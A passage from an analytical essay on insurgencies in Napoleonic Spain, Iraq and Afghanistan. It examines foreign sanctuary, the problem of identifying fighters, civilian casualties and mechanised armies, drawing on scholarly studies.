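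The same separateness limited what the insurgents could achieve. No one could speak for them in negotiations or guarantee a ceasefire, and they had not agreed on a government to replace the one they were fighting. Groups competed for recruits and smuggling income. A better organised rival could absorb or intimidate small groups, and by 2006, in Ashlar's account, al-Qaeda in Iraq had taken control of almost the entire Sunni insurgency. Few Iraqi Sunnis shared its aims. The political scientist Barbara Walter notes that extremist groups have thrived in several civil wars since 2003 even though their goals were far more radical than those of the people they claimed to represent. Staniland's earlier thesis, *Explaining cohesion, fragmentation, and control in insurgent groups*, suggests that this is partly because dense networks can matter more than popularity. But al-Qaeda's control threatened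 the tribes' income and authority, and many tribes eventually turned against it.

The evidence from Anbar may not apply to all of Iraq. Baghdad had more attacks than any other province, and in its mixed neighbourhoods sectarian militias probably mattered more than tribes.

### Which ties outlived the regimes

The Ba'ath party had members in every town, yet it did not return as a national movement. Global Policy's *Book Review* of Staniland's work explains that ruling parties are among the networks least ready for insurgency, while opposition movements and secret militant circles are the most ready. Party members in Iraq had mostly joined for jobs and protection, and their links to colleagues in other provinces ran through offices that no longer existed. Smaller ties inside the party, such as those between cousins or officers who had served together, survived because they were older than the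 party or did not depend on it.

The Taliban were also a ruling party in 2001, but their fronts were older than their government and their schools were in Pakistan, beyond American reach, so they kept their horizontal ties almost intact. Their ties to villages had weakened while they were in power, but they rebuilt them after 2002 with the help of communities that Karzai's governors had shut out.

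Spain fits the theory least well. The town councillors, priests and officers on the juntas had served the old state, and the theory predicts that such people would be unready to rebel. They could organise resistance because they and many other Spaniards believed that the state still existed and that its king was only a prisoner, so they did not have to build a new authority in secret. Village and parish ties also remained. A guerrilla leader in Navarre could therefore draw on neighbours who had known him all his life and show them a commission from a government they recognised.

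## Foreign help, safe borders and surviving armies

Relatives and former comrades could raise and hide a band of fighters, but few villages could arm and pay one for years. Outsiders can supply what is missing. RAND divides their help into direct assistance, such as money, weapons, training and diplomatic backing, and sanctuary on foreign territory, where insurgents can rest, train and organise beyond the occupier's reach. A sanctuary makes local defeats easier to recover from. A band that loses a valley can cross the border, treat its wounded, replace its weapons and come back, while the occupier has to keep troops in the valley throughout.

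A friendly army within marching distance helps insurgents even if it sends them no weapons. An occupier who faces only small bands can split his troops into small posts and watch every road and market town. Sixty men behind a wall are fairly safe from a band of a hundred, but not from ten thousand regulars with cannon. When an enemy army is near, the occupier has to keep most of his men together, and the bands move into the areas his troops have left. That army may be foreign or the remnant of the defeated country's own, and the Spanish guerrillas had help from both kinds.

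### The French dilemma in Spain

From 1810 to 1812, French generals needed small detachments to hold roads and gather food, but also a large army to fight Wellington, who could retreat into Portugal whenever they massed against him.

In Navarre in 1812, the French sometimes sent as many as 600 men to escort a messenger, according to the historian Vittorio Scotti Douglas in Theatrum Belli's *La guérilla espagnole dans la guerre contre les armées napoléoniennes*. He cites an estimate that by the end of 1811 the French needed 90,000 men to protect their communications with France. The estimate comes from a 1941 book by the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart and is best treated as rough. Even so, letters went astray or arrived too late to be useful. One that the military governor of Navarre wrote on 24 July 1809 reached Madrid on 28 November.

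The search for food occupied more troops. Napoleon's armies usually lived off the land, but Spain was too poor and too hostile for this to work well. Young (2021), in *The Guerrilla and the Peninsular War*, describes how an officer named Milosewitz led 2,000 men out of Barcelona in October 1809 to seize cattle. At Granollers, twenty miles away, they captured a food depot belonging to the forces blockading the city. Guerrillas from all over the district attacked them on their way back, inflicted 300 casualties and retook the convoy. The French commander in Barcelona sent no more expeditions that far. Scotti Douglas reports that the French army's hospital rate was 20 per cent higher in Spain than in the rest of Europe, and blames poor food. Joseph Bonaparte also struggled to collect taxes. In late 1809 his only regular income came from Madrid and a few other large towns, and it covered less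 than a quarter of his government's ordinary expenses.

These duties left surprisingly few men to fight Wellington, as the figures from Young and Scotti Douglas show.

| Occasion | French troops on paper | Free for the field army | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of Busaco, Portugal, September 1810 | about 360,000 in the peninsula | 62,575 | 17% |
| Marshal Soult's Army of the South, September 1811 | 72,000 | 37,000 | 51% |
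| Battle of Salamanca, July 1812 | about 280,000 in the peninsula | 49,634 | 18% |

The total for 1812 is approximate. It is the July 1811 strength of about 350,000 minus the 70,000 men Napoleon withdrew at the end of that year for his invasion of Russia. Of the men Soult could not take into the field in 1811, 8,500 were sick, and most of the others were in small garrisons or in mobile columns chasing guerrillas.

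The shortage of French troops may have decided the battle of Salamanca. Marshal Marmont met Wellington's 51,937 British, Portuguese and Spanish troops with slightly fewer men. Joseph was bringing another 14,000, enough to give the French a clear advantage. The two were never more than fifty miles apart, but guerrillas captured their dispatches. By Young's account, Marmont did not know that Joseph was coming and fought without him. Further north, a British naval squadron under Sir Home Popham was raiding the coast that summer with the help of local bands, which kept another French army from sending Marmont the infantry he wanted.

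Young gives the guerrillas too much credit when he writes that the 300,000 French troops missing from Busaco were all guarding towns or chasing guerrillas. On 15 July 1811, for example, about 63,000 of the 354,461 French troops in Spain were not fit to fight. Others were besieging Cádiz or facing Spanish regulars in Catalonia. Any occupier would also have needed garrisons in the big cities. The surviving Spanish armies therefore helped keep the French away from Wellington.

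### Did the guerrillas help the allied armies?

In the usual account, Wellington and the guerrillas saved each other, because the French could not mass against one without freeing the other. Esdaile, who has disputed this for much of his career, calls it a historical commonplace in *The Spanish Guerrillas in the Peninsular War*. In a passage that Scotti Douglas quotes to rebut it, Esdaile argues that from the end of 1808 to the beginning of 1812 the guerrillas probably did "more harm on the Allied cause than they did good". In his view, they undermined the regular army's resistance and so hastened the point when the French could turn overwhelming force on the guerrillas and then on Wellington.

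Scotti Douglas estimates that there were at most 65,000 Spanish guerrillas, some of whom fought for only a few days. In the summer of 1811 the four remaining Spanish armies had little more than 70,000 men between them. If most of the guerrillas had enlisted, the regular army would have nearly doubled.

However, many of them, such as deserters and men defending their own valley, would probably not have enlisted. Those who did would have joined an army that the French had repeatedly beaten in open battle. Esdaile's argument is more persuasive about food and cavalry horses, which the bands took directly from the armies, than about men.

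Scotti Douglas is convinced that without the guerrillas Napoleon would have subdued Spain quickly, as he had other countries, though he does not think the guerrillas were the main cause of the French defeat. He bases this partly on casualties. Joseph's aide-de-camp, General Bigarré, wrote that guerrillas killed at least a hundred men a day, or 180,000 in five years. The historian Jean Sarramon counted much more carefully and found that they inflicted 15,888 losses between May 1811 and the end of June 1812. Scotti Douglas treats this as a year's losses and multiplies it by five to get about 80,000, compared with the 45,000 he attributes to Wellington's army.

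Sarramon's count covers fourteen months, so the same method should give about 68,000. Even this is probably too high, because the bands were strongest in 1811 and 1812. Ronald Fraser's separate estimate of 90,000 rests partly on Navarre, where the guerrillas were unusually effective, and the Navarrese figures include prisoners. A total in the tens of thousands still supports the older claim that guerrillas inflicted more losses on the French than Wellington did, but most of the estimated 300,000 French losses would then be due to disease, the Spanish armies and other causes.

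The argument about dispersal is stronger. *Napoleon's Nightmare* (de la Pisa, 2011), a thesis by a Spanish marine officer, accepts that regular armies won the decisive battles but argues that most of those victories would have been defeats without the guerrillas. French officers did not all agree on how much the guerrillas mattered. Jean-Jacques Pelet, who took part in the invasion of Portugal, wrote that the bands "brought delays rather than obstacles" to operations, but that they worsened the army's two greatest difficulties, food and communication.

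Esdaile's end date of early 1812 matters because Napoleon had just withdrawn a fifth of his troops from Spain. The allied victories that followed show that the French had failed to defeat Wellington or the guerrillas while they had the numbers, but not whether the two would have beaten the French at full strength. The French had much more success against the guerrillas in Aragon, far from Wellington, which suggests that the guerrillas needed his army at least as much as it needed them.

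### Pakistan and the Taliban

The Taliban had no friendly army to threaten the Americans, but American troops could not cross Afghanistan's long border with Pakistan in force. Pakistan was officially an American ally and had nuclear weapons, and many of the supplies for foreign troops in Afghanistan passed through it.

Writing for RAND, Jones reports that the leaders of most Afghan insurgent groups lived in Pakistan, and that fighters could rest in its tribal areas and in Balochistan. The Taliban sent weapons and ammunition into Afghanistan by road, including Highway 4 in Kandahar. They also smuggled in bomb components and assembled them in safe houses, and many of their suicide bombers came from Afghan refugee camps in Pakistan. Jones adds that every successful Afghan insurgency since 1979 had a sanctuary in Pakistan. This does not quite fit the 2001 campaign, which he counts as an insurgency,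 because the Northern Alliance fought it from territory it had held inside Afghanistan.

*Unbeatable* calls Pakistan the Taliban's most important source of money, training and military supplies. Donors in the Gulf states also sent a lot of money, and Iran and possibly Russia gave some military help. The study cites the journalist Steve Coll, who reported that by 2008 the American military could see the Pakistani army supporting Taliban fighters at every stage of their service, from training to deployment to leave. Pakistani soldiers fired on American border posts to cover fighters as they crossed.

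It is much less clear who approved this help. In 2008 Jones reported only "some indication" that individuals in the Frontier Corps, a border force, and in Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the army's spy agency, were assisting insurgents. Coll's account implies that assisting them was the policy of the whole army. Because the ISI worked through retired officers, contractors and civilian sympathisers, researchers without access to secret intelligence cannot say reliably how much money changed hands or how far Pakistani officers could direct the Taliban. By 2008 militants were also attacking the Pakistani army and the ISI. This could mean that the state was divided, or that it was fighting some groups while sheltering others.

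Sanctuary in Pakistan probably mattered less to former Taliban fighters' decision to fight again than to the movement's ability to fight under one leadership. The raids and warlords that drove them back to war were inside Afghanistan, but a leadership council that met in Kandahar instead of Quetta would probably not have lasted long.

### Fighters from Syria and bombs from Iran

Iraq's insurgents also received help from neighbouring countries that wanted the American occupation to fail. Volunteers for the Sunni groups came mostly through Syria, where smugglers and sympathisers took them across a desert border about 600 kilometres long. The Syrian government denied helping them, but at the very least it did little to stop them for several years.

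These volunteers were a small minority of the insurgents. In 2005 Anthony Cordesman and Nawaf Obaid of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that foreigners made up between 4 and 10 per cent of the total. In late 2007 the Americans held about 25,000 prisoners in Iraq, of whom roughly 290, or just over 1 per cent, were foreign. The prison figure probably understates the foreign share of the insurgency, because it excludes suicide bombers who died in their attacks.

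Many of the foreigners had come to carry out suicide bombings. In 2007 American troops near Sinjar, close to the Syrian border, captured an al-Qaeda affiliate's personnel records on foreigners who had arrived over the previous year. Researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found that about 41 per cent of those whose nationality was known were Saudi and 19 per cent Libyan. More than half of the men whose intended role was listed had signed up as suicide bombers. A few dozen such men a month could kill hundreds of people in markets and mosques, so the foreigners did far more to spread sectarian war than their numbers suggest. However, the records come from one network and do not cover every foreign fighter in Iraq.

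Iran helped Shia militias with money, training, rockets and a bomb known as an explosively formed penetrator, which fires a slug of metal through armour. There is no reliable count of the fighters who depended on this aid. In 2019 the US Defense Department attributed at least 603 American deaths in Iraq between 2003 and 2011 to Iranian-backed militias, about 17 per cent of the roughly 3,500 Americans killed by hostile action in those years. American officials released the figure while arguing for more pressure on Iran, and it depends on judgements about which group carried out each attack.

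The largest Shia militia received help from Iran but grew out of the network that Muqtada al-Sadr inherited. Iran had older and closer ties to Shia parties that took seats in the American-backed government. It could therefore put pressure on the Americans through the militias without wanting the new Iraqi state to collapse.

Iraq's Sunni groups never had a patron like Pakistan, yet Iraq had far more attacks than Afghanistan in 2005. A large insurgency can therefore grow without a foreign government's support if the country is already full of weapons.

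### Resistance to the Taliban since 2021

In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul, and the Afghan republic that the Americans had backed for twenty years fell. Its large army broke up, and former soldiers and officials soon tried to resist. Their best-known organisation is the National Resistance Front (NRF), led by Ahmad Massoud, whose father had commanded the Northern Alliance. The front tried to hold the Panjshir valley, lost it in September and turned to guerrilla attacks. It had soldiers from the old army, a leader with a famous name and mountains where earlier guerrillas had held out, but very little foreign support.

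Five years later, the NRF and its allies had survived without seriously threatening the Taliban. Long War Journal's *Resistance to Taliban rule persists in Afghanistan* (2026) reported in August that the Taliban were stronger, more united and better equipped than before September 2001. In June the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA (2026), reported that no resistance group held territory and that the Taliban had almost completely defeated the groups even in the NRF's old strongholds of Panjshir and Andarab. The front claims to have 5,000 men in 20 provinces, but the agency could not corroborate this. The front's head of foreign relations, Ali Nazary, claims more than 2,000 operations since 2021, but Long War Journal found only just over 300 on the front's social media account.

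United Nations counts of attacks cover several groups together and show the trend better. Bayan News gives the count from the UN report of September 2024, South Asia Monitor's *Anti-Taliban Front Growing* gives the one for early 2025, and KabulNow's *UN Report Warns of Rising Violence, Rights Violations, and Growing Restrictions* (2026) gives the one for the following winter. The latest count is in the United Nations' *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2026).

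| Period | Attacks by anti-Taliban groups | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Report of September 2024, about three months | 73 | about 24 |
| January to July 2025 | 116 | about 17 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 36 claimed, 14 confirmed | 12 claimed, 5 confirmed |
| 1 February to 13 April 2026 | 18 claimed, 16 confirmed | 8 claimed, 7 confirmed |

The decline may be less steep than it looks. The earlier figures may include unconfirmed attacks, Taliban censorship hides some incidents, and the Afghanistan Freedom Front (AFF), another of the main groups, suspended its operations for about six weeks in early 2026. Still, in 2005, the fourth year after their defeat, the Taliban and their allies were carrying out about 130 attacks a month, compared with about 17 a month by the Taliban's opponents at the same stage.

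Foreign help is an obvious difference between the Taliban of 2005 and the NRF, but not the only one. The Taliban fought foreign soldiers who did not speak their language and a weak government whose police robbed villagers. The NRF fights Afghans who spent twenty years organising in the same countryside. Most of its members are Tajiks, while Afghanistan's largest ethnic group is Pashtun. Lowy Institute's *The fragmentation of resistance in Afghanistan* notes that the front operates separately from the AFF, and a third movement has its own exiled general. The NRF has some shelter abroad, since its headquarters are in Tajikistan, according to EUAA. But it lacks a rear base where its fighters can train and rearm, and no government will openly pay for them.

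Fighting picked up in the summer of 2026. According to Saraj's *The Beginning of the End of Taliban 2.0 in Afghanistan* (2026), a new group briefly captured a district centre in Badakhshan, in the north-east, on 17 July, and the AFF then took parts of Zebak, another district in the province. The evidence does not justify the confidence of that title. On 20 August Taliban forces ambushed and killed the NRF commander Hasib Panjshiri and two other commanders, according to Adams's *Inside the Taliban Intelligence Operation That Killed Hasib Panjshiri* (2026). The Afghanistan United Front, which began fighting only that month, claimed 126 attacks in 22 provinces by 13 November, according to Radio Pakistan's *Armed resistance groups claim expansion of attacks against Taliban in Afghanistan* (2026). Both the group and the Pakistani state broadcaster have reasons to make the resistance look large.

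Pakistan's position has reversed. It accuses the Taliban of sheltering militants who attack Pakistan, and the two countries fought openly from late February 2026, with air strikes on Kabul and Kandahar. The Taliban foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, now accuses Pakistan of trying to destabilise Afghanistan and claims that thousands of armed men have gathered along the border, according to IANS's *Taliban accuses Pakistan of backing armed resistance groups amid escalating border tensions* (2026). Pakistan calls this propaganda, and analysts disagree about how much support, if any, it gives the armed groups. In August its information ministry blamed the Badakhshan violence on Afghanistan's internal problems, as Geo News reported in *Pakistan rejects Afghan Taliban claims of involvement in Badakhshan violence* (2026). If Pakistan is helping, the groups that became more active that summer are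 no longer a clear example of resistance without foreign support.

### Starting an insurgency and keeping it going

The order of events suggests that outside help mainly prolongs and enlarges insurgencies rather than starting them. Juan Martín, known as El Empecinado, was attacking French couriers in April 1808, and on 6 June the junta of Seville told the provinces to fight in small bands, cut bridges and deny the enemy food. British troops did not land in Portugal until August. In Iraq, local men with looted shells began attacking the Americans within weeks of the fall of Baghdad. The NRF also started without a sponsor and has so far remained small. Afghanistan after 2001 is harder to classify because the Taliban's leaders were in Pakistan from the start. Their men had their own reasons to fight, but nobody can know what they would have done if Pakistan had arrested the leadership in 2002.

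In RAND's data on 90 insurgencies, those with support from a foreign state won more than half the time. Those that relied on non-state backers, such as emigrants or foreign militant networks, won just over 30 per cent of the time, and those with no outside support won 17 per cent. Insurgents with a sanctuary won about 43 per cent of the time.

These differences are large, but foreign help may not explain all of them. Governments prefer to back rebels who already look capable of winning, so some of the aided groups would have done well anyway. The data also include only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people and averaged at least 100 deaths a year. They omit groups that ran out of money and ammunition before reaching that level, so the true success rate of insurgents without outside help is probably below 17 per cent.

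## Why occupiers could not tell fighters from civilians

Foreign weapons and a safe border helped insurgents only if the occupier could not find the fighters once they returned to their neighbours. In 1810 a French general in Spain complained that the great difficulty was finding the guerrillas, not fighting them. Nearly two centuries later, an American officer on patrol in an Afghan village said, "Two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you", and added that his job was to work out which two. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas quotes both men in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) to illustrate what he calls the identification problem. Irregular fighters and their helpers look like everyone else, and the people around them either do not know who they are or, more often, will not say.

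An army that cannot identify its enemy wastes most of its effort. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. Insurgents can easily recognise uniformed soldiers, but they have the same trouble identifying informers. Between 1942 and 1944 the French Resistance lost more people through betrayal by its own members than through German action. An occupier can therefore do great damage with few troops if informers name the insurgents.

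### Control comes before information

Kalyvas thinks civilians' preferences are a poor guide to which side they will inform for, because people in a war zone do what the armed men in front of them demand. He gives the example of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a farmer could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Vietcong could then report that 90 per cent of villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief could report that over 95 per cent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists.

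Kalyvas argues that control matters more than preference. A side controls a place if it can stay there day and night, protect the people who help it and punish those who help its enemy. He sorts places into five zones. The government or occupier fully controls zone 1 and dominates zone 2, the two sides are evenly matched in zone 3, and the insurgents dominate zone 4 and fully control zone 5.

Much of the useful information comes from denunciation, in which an ordinary person names a neighbour. A villager may want a neighbour killed out of conviction or because of an old grudge, but the neighbour's family may guess who talked and denounce the villager to the other side, which will kill her. She will talk only if her gain from the neighbour's death is greater than the loss of her own life multiplied by the probability of being killed. Kalyvas illustrates this with a gain of 33 and a loss of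 100, so she stays silent unless the risk is below about one in three. An occupier can lower that risk by keeping troops in the village. If the troops arrive at noon and leave before dark, the risk hardly changes, however much she dislikes the insurgents.

Kalyvas calls violence selective when it targets people for their own actions. He expects most of it in zones 2 and 4, where one side is strong enough to protect its informants but still has enemies there. In zones 1 and 5, which one side fully controls, hardly anyone dares to work for the other. In zone 3 people keep quiet because either side could punish them, so neither side can identify many of its enemies. A newly arrived occupier typically holds the towns and only visits the countryside, so it has little information about the places it most needs to search.

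A British officer in Malaya described the problem as a set of vicious circles. The army could not use its strength without information, people would not give information while they feared the guerrillas, and the fear would not end until the army had killed the guerrillas. In Afghanistan in 2002, with fewer than one foreign soldier for every 1,000 inhabitants, the Americans could not break this cycle in most of the countryside.

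Other sources of information are weaker. Photographs and captured documents are hard to interpret. Paid informers are expensive and easy to spot in villages. Kalyvas reports that most writers think torture produces false confessions and discourages enemies from surrendering, though he concedes that hard evidence is lacking.

Small practical arrangements can affect whether people give information. An American officer who served twice in Afghanistan recalls in War on the Rocks that, during his first deployment, local people could inform only by coming to the base's gate in daylight, where anyone might see them. During his second, his unit and its Afghan partners concentrated on collecting information, and tips led them to insurgents' financiers and forgers. One officer's account is weak evidence, since much else may have changed between the two deployments, but being seen at the gate is the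 kind of risk Kalyvas describes.

### Bounties, detentions and night raids in Afghanistan

Much of what people tell an occupier is false. Kalyvas separates political denunciations, which people make out of loyalty to a cause, from malicious ones, which they make to settle private quarrels. A newly arrived foreign officer who works through an interpreter usually cannot tell when an accusation stems from a quarrel over land or a marriage, though someone who knows the village might.

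The Americans made this worse in Afghanistan by offering rewards. The historian Mike Martin, quoted in *Unbeatable*, says they did not understand that people would denounce anyone they were feuding with, or even innocent people, for the money. In Kalyvas's model, a bounty raises x for honest and dishonest accusers alike. American special forces sent captured Taliban suspects to detention centres at Bagram, north of Kabul, and Guantánamo Bay, so a man with no link to the Taliban could be detained because a neighbour wanted his field.

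The Americans also got names from Karzai's warlord governors, who could denounce their own rivals as Taliban. Kalyvas argues that occupiers need local agents to use violence selectively, and that relying on them divides the population and helps turn a war of occupation into a civil war. In Helmand and Kandahar those agents already had enemies, who in effect became the Americans' enemies too.

Soldiers raided homes at night because a wanted man was more likely to be there and surprise gave him less time to escape or fight. But armed strangers entering a family's rooms caused deep offence, and neighbours often could not tell whether the soldiers had good evidence. Kalyvas points out that selective violence deters people only if they believe it is selective. A raid on the right house could therefore frighten innocent neighbours almost as much as a raid on the wrong one. One elder told Farrell's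 researchers that he had welcomed the Taliban's return to his district "because of the cruelties of the Americans".

### The arithmetic of misdirected strikes

In *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009), Kress and Szechtman of the US Naval Postgraduate School built a mathematical model of how poor information harms a government's fight against insurgents. It follows the two sides over time and links intelligence, civilian casualties, recruitment and reinforcements. A single round of strikes, with invented numbers, illustrates the central idea.

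Suppose that I insurgents live in a population of P people, and that the government carries out S strikes, each of which hits one person. Good information guides a share m of the strikes, and these always hit an insurgent. The remaining strikes fall on people at random, so each has a probability of I/P of hitting an insurgent by luck. Then:

- Insurgents removed = S × (m + (1 − m) × I/P)
- Civilians harmed = S × (1 − m) × (1 − I/P)

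Dividing the first number by the second gives the break-even point, the number of new recruits per civilian harmed that would exactly replace the insurgents removed. The table shows results for a population of 1,000,000 with 10,000 insurgents and 500 strikes.

| Share of well-informed strikes (m) | Insurgents hit | Civilians hit | Break-even recruits per civilian harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 495 | 0.01 |
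| 0.3 | 154 | 346 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 302 | 198 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 9.1 |

With no information, the strikes backfire even if only one harmed civilian in a hundred leads to a new recruit. Raising m from 0.3 to 0.6 more than triples the break-even rate, because the strikes hit more insurgents and fewer civilians.

The number of strikes, S, does not affect the break-even point because it cancels out in the division. If m is 0.3 and every ten civilians harmed lead to six recruits, the 500 strikes would leave the insurgency about 54 people larger, and 5,000 strikes would leave it about 540 larger. More strikes only make the insurgency grow or shrink faster.

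In Kress and Szechtman's fuller model, even good intelligence may only contain an insurgency, not defeat it, according to INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a press release from the society that published their article. The simple version can produce the same outcome if insurgents become harder to find as their numbers fall. Suppose that every four civilians harmed lead to one recruit. Strikes with m at 0.3 would shrink the insurgency, but if m fell to 0.2 as fewer fighters remained, recruits would roughly replace losses and the insurgency would stop shrinking.

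The simple version leaves out the possibilities that frightened people stop helping insurgents instead of joining them, and that killing civilians reduces m because their relatives stop passing on tips. It treats a novice as a full replacement for an experienced bomb-maker and assumes that he joins at once. It also leaves out civilians whom the insurgents kill, and recruits who join for unrelated reasons. Finally, it counts only physical harm. In Helmand in 2007, many people believed that British troops were there to destroy the poppy crop, which was most farmers' main income, and this belief helped set off a revolt. The British had paid compensation, but according to *Unbeatable* corrupt local officials ran the scheme and the farmers got nothing.

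It is very hard to measure how many people join an insurgency for each civilian harmed, because insurgents seldom publish lists of who joined and why. Most researchers have instead counted later attacks or tips from civilians.

### What happened after civilians died

Indiscriminate violence hits people regardless of what they have done, usually because the attacker cannot identify the guilty. Kalyvas argues that it is likely to backfire, because obeying soldiers who punish the innocent and the guilty alike brings no safety, and joining the other side may be safer. In German-occupied Poland, members of the resistance often had answers ready for the police, friends who could bribe an official, and better identity papers than other people. People who had stayed out of the resistance were less careful because they assumed their innocence would protect them.

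Armies use indiscriminate violence anyway, mainly because it takes less effort than finding the right person. Kalyvas argues that such violence is counterproductive, but he calls this a conjecture because researchers lacked controlled comparisons of places with and without it. Detailed records from Iraq and Afghanistan have since made better comparisons possible.

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro used records of when and where violence occurred in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in an area tended to rise after coalition forces killed civilians there, but to fall after insurgents did, except in Sunni areas. People in those areas apparently did not punish the insurgents for such deaths, so where the insurgency was strongest, killing civilians did more harm to the coalition's position than to the insurgents'. In the 2010 version of the study, Condra and Shapiro report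 that the effect lasted less than four weeks and was greatest in mixed and highly urban districts.

A short effect suggests that people briefly withheld information, since recruiting and training new fighters would take longer. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, tested this directly with declassified figures on tips to the coalition. Heavy fighting could both kill civilians and scare off informants, so simply comparing casualties with tips would mislead. They therefore relied on chance differences in whether similar firefights killed civilians. Tips fell after government forces killed civilians. This is the best evidence that m depends on how an army behaves, although the casualty figures come from press reports, which probably miss deaths in places that journalists could not reach.

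Afghans seem to have reacted more slowly and for longer. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found that civilian deaths in an Afghan area had no immediate effect but led to more insurgent violence there over a period of months. Deaths in other areas, such as those from a distant air strike that went wrong, made no difference. They conclude that propaganda and lost tips were not responsible, which leaves local anger and revenge as the remaining explanations. They found no similar long-term reaction in Iraq. The two Iraqi results are compatible if Iraqis mostly reacted by withholding tips for a few weeks.

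Jacob Shapiro, who worked on all three studies, gave figures for the Afghan effect at a public talk in Washington that RFE/RL reported. In an average district, avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack over the next six weeks. In Helmand, avoiding ten such incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty. Civilian deaths made the war worse, but effects this modest can account for only part of the steep growth in attacks after 2005.

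There is also evidence that indiscriminate force can deter civilians from helping insurgents in the short term. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, cites research by the political scientist Jason Lyall on Chechnya, where Russian artillery shelled villages more or less at random between 2000 and 2005. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar ones that were not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. A Vietcong official whom Kalyvas quotes similarly observed that his movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and weaker where shelling was frequent.

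Kalyvas's theory allows for these cases, because he expects indiscriminate violence to succeed where one side is far stronger and its opponent cannot protect anyone. People under constant shelling may flee or beg the insurgents to leave. But attacks from one village can fall without the insurgency weakening, since fighters can move to the next valley. *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), a Military Times extract from a book by Jacqueline Hazelton, goes further and argues that compellence, the coercion of opponents, explains why some governments defeat insurgents. The Dupuy Institute's summary of the wider research found no clear, direct relationship between civilian casualties and success against insurgents. Harming civilians can therefore reduce the tips an occupier receives and provoke attacks without determining who wins the war.

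### Mechanised armies and lost information

States have become much worse at defeating insurgents. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the weaker side used guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War but only 40 per cent afterwards. For other states the figure fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

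Lyall and Wilson blame much of the decline on vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies consisted mostly of infantry who got their food locally, so soldiers dealt with villagers constantly and learned who mattered and who hated whom. A modern army brings its fuel, spare parts and fast food from home. It needs many of its soldiers to drive and repair machines, and its troops live on large bases and travel through towns in armoured vehicles.

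To test this, they divided armies since 1918 into four groups by the number of soldiers per vehicle. After allowing for foreign support, occupation and other factors, the estimated chance of victory was half as high for the most mechanised group as for the least. The plausible range for this reduction runs from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. But governments may send helicopters to wars that are already going badly, which would produce the same pattern even if helicopters did no harm.

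Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that served in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–2004.

| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| People in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols per day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
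| Soldiers lost | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th covers a larger task force of 35,000 soldiers, so the gap is even larger than it appears. On its patrols, the 101st handed out the number of an anonymous telephone line so that people could inform without being seen at the gate of a base. Tips rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week by September and 370 by January. The 4th made nearly 10,000 arrests, more than any other division in Iraq, but it often could not tell whom it had caught. The Army's inspector general found that it was "grabbing whole villages". It also took relatives of suspected insurgents hostage.

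The city of Sharqat lay on the boundary between the two divisions. Foot patrols from the 101st regularly covered the eastern half, while vehicles from the 4th occasionally passed through the western half. As disorder grew in the west, the mayor repeatedly asked to have the whole city placed under the 101st. The occupation authority refused because it did not want to set a precedent.

The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, and the 4th had the highest known rate of any American division. This is weak evidence about the effect of vehicles, because the two areas were politically very different. The 101st's area included Kurds who had welcomed the invasion, while the 4th held Tikrit, Saddam's home region, where many people had lost jobs and power. The 101st also had more helicopters, 161 against 96, so by Lyall and Wilson's battlefield measure it was the more mechanised division. Wilson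 had served as the 101st's chief of plans, and much of the evidence comes from the division's records. He and Lyall call the comparison suggestive, not definitive.

The figures on tips and arrests are more useful than those on attacks because they relate directly to how much information soldiers had. The 101st, which patrolled on foot, learned more than the 4th but lost more than twice as many people. The knowledge also did not last. Officers noticed that tips fell as their tour neared its end, because Iraqis did not yet trust the division that would replace them. Lyall and Wilson argued that no technology could replace this kind of local knowledge, but they were writing before AI surveillance.

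Later studies cast doubt on the idea that vehicles make armies more dangerous to civilians. Mehrl studied conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and found no link between a government's mechanisation and the number of civilians its forces deliberately killed. But rebels killed more civilians when the armies they faced were more mechanised. He thinks two effects of armour on government forces may cancel out. Mechanised forces know less about whom to target, but they are stronger in battle and so have less need to coerce people.

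*Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?* (Van Wie and Walden, 2023) found that mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer accidental civilian casualties than units on foot. Crews behind armour have more accurate guns and time to check a target before firing. Soldiers in the open shoot back at once when they come under fire, and may call in artillery. Van Wie notes that the finding does not show which kind of unit is better at defeating insurgents.

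He thinks that depends mostly on how commanders use their troops. In 2006 an American brigade built around tanks arrived in Ramadi, the capital of Anbar, when insurgents controlled most of the city. It used its armour to clear them out, then set up 12 outposts among the population and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months as local people helped the brigade find the remaining cells. Tribes in Anbar were turning against al-Qaeda in the same months, so the brigade's methods do not fully explain the decline. Even so, a heavily mechanised unit could evidently collect information once its soldiers lived in the city.

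### French reprisals in Spain

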